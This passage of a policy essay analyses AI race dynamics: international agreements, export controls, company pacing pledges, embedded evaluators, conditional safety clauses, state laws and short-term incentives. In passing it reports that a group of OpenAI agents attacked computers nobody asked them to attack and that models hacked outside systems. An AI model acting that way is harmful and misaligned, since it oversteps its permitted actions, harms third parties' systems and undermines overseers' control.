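Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

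The alerts could add information if signers send them, but the Call does very little to change incentives. A company that delayed a release for outside testing would lose time to Google, which promised nothing, and the words "where appropriate" let the company avoid the delay. Still, two leading American developers joined an international commitment that their own government stayed out of.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). So far this is only an appeal. Independent overseers would give states more information, and might change their incentives if they could punish violations, but the great powers would first have to accept them. Four days before Guterres's call, Trump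 had opposed global rules in Shenzhen, saying they could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chatham House adds that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its agreements tend to be watered down to what the least willing member will accept.

The UN might contribute more through its new scientific panel on AI. If states race partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, a shared assessment that they trust could bring some of them closer to preferring a pause, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem.

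### Export controls

Export controls change what states can do and carry penalties, but each country imposes them for its own advantage, without the other's agreement.

The most advanced chip China can buy from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, is the second-tier H200, and even that requires an American licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls further. AsiaOne reports that the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to a Caixin headline on 24 November, the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies, one of them linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American officials evidently believe that their earlier controls had gaps.

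China proposed controls of its own in October, covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft restricts deploying certain models abroad but doesn't restrict people abroad from using them through websites or apps. It also exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. The draft governs what leaves China, so it gives Chinese developers little reason to be more careful at home.

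Chip controls might preserve an American lead, but they might also make China more hostile, which in the race models can cancel the benefit.

Their effect on verification is mixed as well. American officials can see from licences where many advanced chips go, and a future agreement could build on those records. But Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will lose a large part of the supply chain that makes chips easy to count. The United States may therefore be weakening its future ability to verify an agreement in order to slow China down now.

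Chip controls are also one of the few things Washington could offer to relax in return for restraint. Keeping them out of the September talks probably made the incident channel easier to agree on, but left negotiators with little to trade for anything more ambitious.

### Is anarchy a matter of degree?

States nonetheless keep many promises that nobody can force them to keep. They deliver one another's mail, follow common rules for air traffic and mostly leave one another's embassies alone. The legal scholar Louis Henkin argued in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states obey nearly all of international law nearly all of the time. On this view, some AI agreements could be useful even if nobody can enforce them.

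George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most of their agreements because most agreements require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. For example, a country has reason to deliver foreign mail even without a treaty, because it would soon have trouble sending its own mail abroad if it didn't. Agreements that require a real sacrifice need stronger enforcement, so high compliance with undemanding agreements is little evidence of how states would behave under demanding ones.

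Agreements on AI seem hard to trust, even though the United States and China sometimes keep agreements that require a sacrifice. Ng reports that they have extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, although each has industries that would like more protection. But each country publishes its tariffs, so cheating on the truce would be obvious, and the other could respond within weeks. A secret training run might go unnoticed for months, and if it gave one state a decisive advantage, the other might be unable to respond.

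The reply works well for some AI agreements. States have reason to describe incidents in common terms, share some testing methods and warn each other about an AI system that has escaped control, since none would gain much by cheating. It works less well for limits on large training runs, where inspectors can see a good deal but a violator might gain a lot. It is weakest for an agreement not to use a powerful system that one state has already built in secret.

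Anarchy is a matter of degree in another way too. David Lake argued in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that some states accept some authority from a stronger one, often in return for protection. The United States has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, at some cost to their companies. An American-led group could therefore set safety conditions for any country that needed its chips, and enforce them by refusing to sell. Such a group would most need to include China, which is working to do without those chips.

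## Competing firms and their safety promises

Unlike states, firms have a government above them. Suppose two companies in one country would each gain $500 million by skipping three months of safety tests. If their government requires the tests, reliably catches violators and fines them $600 million, both companies do better by testing, and neither has to trust the other. Nobody can impose such a law on both the United States and China.

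But a government has to be willing to pass a safety law. The Trump administration at first saw AI as a race, mainly with China, and thought the best way to win was to leave companies alone, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026, Trump signed an order reviving government review of powerful models before release, but the order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft. PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says that Trump put off signing the draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI. So both fear of a foreign rival and industry lobbying can weaken safety laws.

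### Why the usual incentives may be weak

In most industries, even companies that care only about profit have reasons to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, names three. Customers pay more for safe products and leave after a failure, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. If everyone knew exactly how risky each product was and companies paid for all the harm they caused, they would spend the right amount on safety.

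Customers, courts and regulators may all give firms weaker incentives to make AI safe than to make other products safe. Customers can't inspect a complex model, and its developer may not understand it well either. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method if the first failure might be a catastrophe. Courts work best when a victim can identify who did the harm and the culprit can pay. An AI disaster could cost more than any company or insurer has, and some of the victims might not have been born yet. Regulators need detailed knowledge of a technology that changes quickly, and a company that dislikes a country's rules can threaten to leave.

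A sudden leap in capability would weaken these incentives further. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that gets more than a decade ahead of everyone else in cyberattack and cyberdefence. It could profit from undermining its competitors, whatever customers thought of its product.

Competition adds to the problem. In the worst case, companies cut safety so far that even the winner barely benefits. Like Grey and Segerie, the paper credits regulation, liability and market pressure with preventing this in the drug industry.

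Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, so coming first may not be worth much, which would give companies less reason to race. The people who run companies also care about things other than money. Assuming that they care only about money is a useful worst case, but Askell and colleagues warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling.

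The paper also lists five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust one another, they all gain a lot from cooperating, they lose little by cooperating when others don't, they gain little by cheating, and they all lose a lot if everyone cheats. Cooperating here only means keeping safety spending at an acceptable level, and companies can still compete over everything else.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes similar competitive pressures. It reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most of this risk management is voluntary.

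### The call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

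Many of the signatories influence how fast AI develops, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Abraham and colleagues thought states would need such common knowledge of the danger before they slowed down.

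However, the statement doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would be as willing to sign it as rivals in a stag hunt. It is only modest evidence against deadlock, because a company gives up little by signing.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

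1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

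Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed its CEO's call for a slowdown the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, as a researcher at his company noted when she signed the July statement.

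Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company can therefore release a new model without breaking a promise to pace itself. Such a promise is also hard to test, because an outsider would have to know how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

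The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still race its competitors.

The layers might catch unintentional carelessness, but they do less to stop executives who knowingly ignore warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions this report alongside the accord. An independent board committee is meant to help in such cases, but it can do so only if the warnings reach it and it is willing to overrule the chief executive.

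The signing also showed how differently people understood the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions that laws may eventually follow, which is consistent with both views.

### What companies did in the autumn

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and promises that METR will publish its results.

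METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so his pledge partly extended work already under way.

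METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Anthropic's own index of capabilities gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. A legal limit on the pace of progress would need a measure that companies couldn't dispute so easily.

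Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections also arises here, between companies in one country. METR could at least say that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

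Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The releases show how close the race is, but they are weak evidence about whether the companies meant what they said in September, because much of the work on these models was probably done before then.

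On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. He also described what Anthropic was doing already. The steps differ a good deal in how well anyone outside the company can check them:

| Step | What Anthropic reports | What outsiders can check |
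|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A METR team has employee-like access | METR's conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |
| Later training | It moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January | Very little, because training happens inside the company |
| Waiting period | It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Nothing directly, though evaluators could inspect records of how staff use the model |
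| Security work | It found and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems | Only the total that the company gives |
| Held-back models | It paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one | Whether a new model goes on sale |

The training delay is probably the biggest sacrifice among these steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival is level with Anthropic on Epoch's index, so a delay that long could put Anthropic behind. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety work wasn't far enough along by January.

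### Fourteen days

Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90. This gap is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the collective action problem among AI companies, because the same person has said how long he would like everyone to wait and how long his own company will wait alone. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

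Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level once it begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower part of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. Either delay would be shorter in practice because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

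A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If each model takes 90 days to produce its successor, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations from about 4 a year to 3.5. If each takes only a week, the same wait reduces the number from 52 a year to about 17, and a 90-day wait reduces it to fewer than 4. So the promise slows development only a little at the present pace, but would do more to slow a runaway process, which The Straits Times reports Amodei wanted to prevent.

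It would still bind only Anthropic, and the company would have some discretion over what it covers. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier and to research meant to improve capabilities. Somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and whether a study counts as capabilities research if it makes models both safer and more capable.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to have before going further. Several let the company relax its safeguards if its rivals are less careful.

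OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) says the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

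Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3 argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

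There is a good argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make a dangerous weapon, withholding a similar one may prevent little harm. The clauses also help meet one of Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation by reducing what a company loses when others fail to reciprocate. A company might never make the promise without such a clause.

Each company decides for itself whether a rival has triggered its clause, and it does so when it has the most to gain from saying yes. If several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI's condition limits how far safeguards can fall, but a company can meet it by keeping its own slightly stronger than the worst developer's.

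A developer's commitment to hold back any model that fails its safety tests works somewhat like Westinghouse's brake, although a person has to apply it. If the commitment holds only while rivals also act safely, it may lapse in the middle of a race, when it is needed most. Companies also rewrite their safety policies often, so even a commitment without exceptions may last only until the next version.

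### Too dangerous to release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies doubt their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

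OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Two dozen unnamed sources can't show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees, but they agree with what the companies' leaders have said in public.

Anthropic points out in its reply that a company that withholds a model gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one. The company can therefore look restrained while competing as hard as before. The public also learns less about the model, because outside researchers can't test it. A waiting period for internal research deals with part of this problem, and so do embedded evaluators, who are among the few outsiders able to see such models.

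### Can competition push safety up?

Amodei argues for having a careful company at the frontier because it can start a "race to the top". His second essay describes this as showing that safe practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety methods. When researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers.

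Most of this evidence is his account of his own company, but the history of safety frameworks gives some independent support. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such documents, so rivalry wasn't the only reason the frameworks spread. Once they had spread, competition also became a reason to weaken them.

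Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading a race to the top also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how safe "the top" is, and he thinks Anthropic's version is far from adequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also admits that a company in second place can lead a race to the top to some extent, which weakens the argument for being first.

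Anthropic's delay suggests that a company whose leaders want to slow down can do so somewhat by itself. Sacks's praise for the accord implies that companies that have accepted responsibility shouldn't need a law. But one careful developer removes only part of the danger, and it may lose its customers to the others. Amodei also argues against stopping altogether, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

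That fear could also be a reason not to regulate. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, the premise that governments can't risk strict rules at home is weaker.

### Who benefits from the rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want the industry to design its own regulation. He argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it has already adopted. He expects Anthropic to revise them whenever they get in its way.

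Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf's best point is his reply that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He expects evaluators without that power to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn will sooner or later apply for those employees' jobs. If they earn the same, someone with an interest in the company is probably paying them.

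METR's first assessment partly addresses this. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. But the evaluators cannot stop anything, and they have access only as long as Anthropic consents.

Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing. Even the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. The second essay calls for a federal law and, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

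The charge of protecting incumbents still deserves attention, because a rule that slowed every leading developer equally would tend to preserve their current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A solution to a collective action problem should do this, but companies agreeing to limit competition for their own benefit could make the same claim.

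Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. American companies can generally share safety research or develop common tests, but an agreement on when to release models or how fast to improve them looks much more like an illegal agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

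Askell and colleagues explain why that assumption can fail. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but it benefits their customers, while a race that cuts safety harms outsiders. Courts are poorly equipped to distinguish a useful safety agreement from a cartel, but a legislature can write the limit into law or allow companies to coordinate under official supervision. This is probably what Amodei meant when he wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. So the second step of his plan depends on government as much as the third does.

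### What state laws add

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises, but several states have passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

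These laws make some promises legally binding. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law in California, whereas under the White House accord it risks embarrassment. The audits in Illinois should also address part of Karpf's objection, since a company can't end them when it dislikes the results.

A company still writes its own framework and can change it. California requires it to publish any important change within 30 days and to justify it. A company that relaxed its safeguards because of a careless rival could therefore comply by publishing the change and giving that reason. The requirement might discourage weak excuses, and it would alert the public and other developers that the company had relaxed its safeguards.

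The penalties are small as well. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the smallest company the law covers takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a company can gain hundreds of millions of dollars by skipping tests, the fine alone won't deter it, though the prospect of being caught might.

Congress could override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a White House proposal to do so without creating a new regulator. It had not become law by July 2026. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, American developers would have fewer binding rules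 than they have now.

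## Short-term incentives in politics and business

People often call the fifth premise, that leaders discount the future, short-termism, but the word covers three different problems.

### Discounting, present bias and tenure

A high discount rate is a steady preference for sooner over later. At 5 percent a year, a leader counts $100 million of harm ten years away as about $61 million today.

Present bias makes people's preferences shift as the time to act gets near. Economists often model it by multiplying all future costs and benefits by the same fraction, say one half. Suppose a safety review costs 10 and prevents harm worth 15 a year later. When a manager plans the review a year ahead, she halves both figures, and the review looks worth 2.5. When the time comes, she counts the cost in full but still halves the benefit, so the review looks like a loss of 2.5. She puts it off for a year,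 intending to do it then.

A short time in a job can make even a patient person act impatiently. An official who has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year, and who cares only about what happens while in post, gives a harm ten years away about 11 percent of the weight of the same harm today, because the chance of still being in post by then is 0.8^10.

The table shows how much weight each kind of leader gives to a future harm:

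| Years until the harm | Discount rate of 5% | Present bias of one half | 20% yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 61% | 50% | 11% |
| 30 | 23% | 50% | 0.1% |

The official is an extreme case, since most people still care somewhat about their reputation, party and country after they leave office. If the official cared half as much about harms that occur after leaving office as about those that occur before, the weight given to a harm ten years away would rise from 11 to about 55 percent.

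The remedies differ too. A manager with present bias might welcome a law that forced her to do next year's review, because she already wants to do it. Deferred bonuses, or liability that continues after executives leave, would help with short tenure. Neither kind of remedy would persuade someone who cares little about what happens in the 2040s.

### What voters reward

Voters partly determine how patient elected leaders can be. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. They compared federal spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

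Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The government spent nearly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

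It isn't clear that impatience explains this, despite the paper's title. Voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded relief spending about equally whether the researchers counted three years of it or only the last year before the election. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters are unwilling to pay before a disaster has happened, rather than especially shortsighted about timing. Comparing one year with three is a weak test of this, because it shows that voters remember past spending, not how much they value preventing damage that would occur after the election.

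The finding that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals is a better clue. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no votes either, although its benefits come quickly. The evidence therefore supports the premise about impatience no better than the premise that much of the benefit of safety goes to others. A voter who gets a cheque after a flood knows whom to thank, but people protected by the timely shutdown of an AI system would get no such sign that they had benefited.

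Later work offers other explanations. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may not give politicians credit for prevention, because they can't easily tell whether the spending is needed or is a favour to a politician's friends. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found opposition comes from poor information about the advantages of preparedness, not a lack of experience with disasters. If so, better information might help, though it would do little to persuade voters who understood the benefits and didn't care.

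Politicians can also make preparedness more visible. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that something other than the grants may explain the difference.

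A disaster can do the same for a while. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Late that year, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The change in the question explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it. A serious AI accident might give politicians a similarly brief opportunity to pass safety laws.

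### What managers give up

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They report that 78 percent admitted to sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The 2004 working version reports that 78 percent "would give up" value, which is a weaker claim because it concerns willingness, not past conduct. Most of them would make only a small sacrifice (52 percent of the sample), while 24 percent would make a moderate one and 2 percent a large one.

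Still, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety testing at an AI company is a similar expense, because cutting it improves this quarter's figures and any damage appears later.

The problem is mostly one of job security, and the executives weren't necessarily impatient themselves. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quotes Rajgopal as saying that finance chiefs dislike the system but are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs".

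A survey can't show how much value companies lose. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist came closer in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing: A Puzzle?* (2015). They found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones, especially in industries whose share prices react strongly to earnings news. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan argued that critics had complained of short-termism for decades, so the damage should have reached profits by then, yet profits were high. His argument is a good one for companies as a whole, but high profits don't rule out neglect that harms outsiders rather than the company.

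### Investment and share offerings

AI companies seem willing to wait for profits. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is more than seventeen years of revenue at $11.5 billion a quarter.

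These commitments are long-term bets, but they create short-term pressure because the company has to pay for them whether or not a new model is ready. The pressure isn't severe, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to the accounting effect of a rising share price. But the company needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and a long pause would make that harder.

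A company that waits can lose much more to a rival than to the delay itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose investors value a company at $2 trillion and want a return of 10 percent a year. If a 90-day wait pushed all its future profits back by 90 days and changed nothing else, the company's value would fall by about 2.3 percent, or $46 billion. A 14-day wait would cost about $7 billion. If the 90-day wait also let a rival take a tenth of the profits permanently, the company would lose about another $195 billion, roughly four times the cost of the delay alone. Fixed bills for computing power would add to the cost of the delay.

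Selling shares to the public could shorten a company's planning horizon by exposing it to quarterly earnings targets. Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies do it anyway because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

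OpenAI's decision to delay going public is evidence that firms can resist short-term incentives. On 12 September, Sam Altman ruled out an offering in 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) adds that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". If he meant it, he gave up easy access to a great deal of money partly to avoid distraction or pressure from shareholders.

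However, OpenAI had other reasons to wait. *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that the company was considering 2027 because technology shares were unstable. A few days later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI also still has investors while it stays private, and by late October, Primack writes, it was said to be raising another $30 billion from them. So safety may have influenced the date, but OpenAI probably gave up less by waiting than it seems.

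Karpf draws the opposite lesson from Anthropic. He argues that Amodei's concern about safety "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because he didn't delay going public. This is a fair challenge, but selling shares also pays for safety work, and a company that refused the money might fall behind others that took it. A company obsessed with its next quarter would not have announced a six-week training delay in the same month as its share sale, as Anthropic did. However, Anthropic had not yet faced investors after a bad quarter.

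Anthropic's founders are also harder to dismiss than the finance chiefs in the survey. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving them largely in control through a special class of share. That lets them accept a poor quarter, though they will still need investors' goodwill to raise more money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned investors in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning mainly protects a company from shareholder lawsuits, but it would also make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they never expected safety to cost money.

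### The midterm elections

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, heavy spending against AI regulation was a poor way to win close races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts $250 million of spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries. The industries' super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after. Across the twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

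Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs limits on AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. They also cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks consider it unclear how much AI affected the results. Democrats did well overall, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

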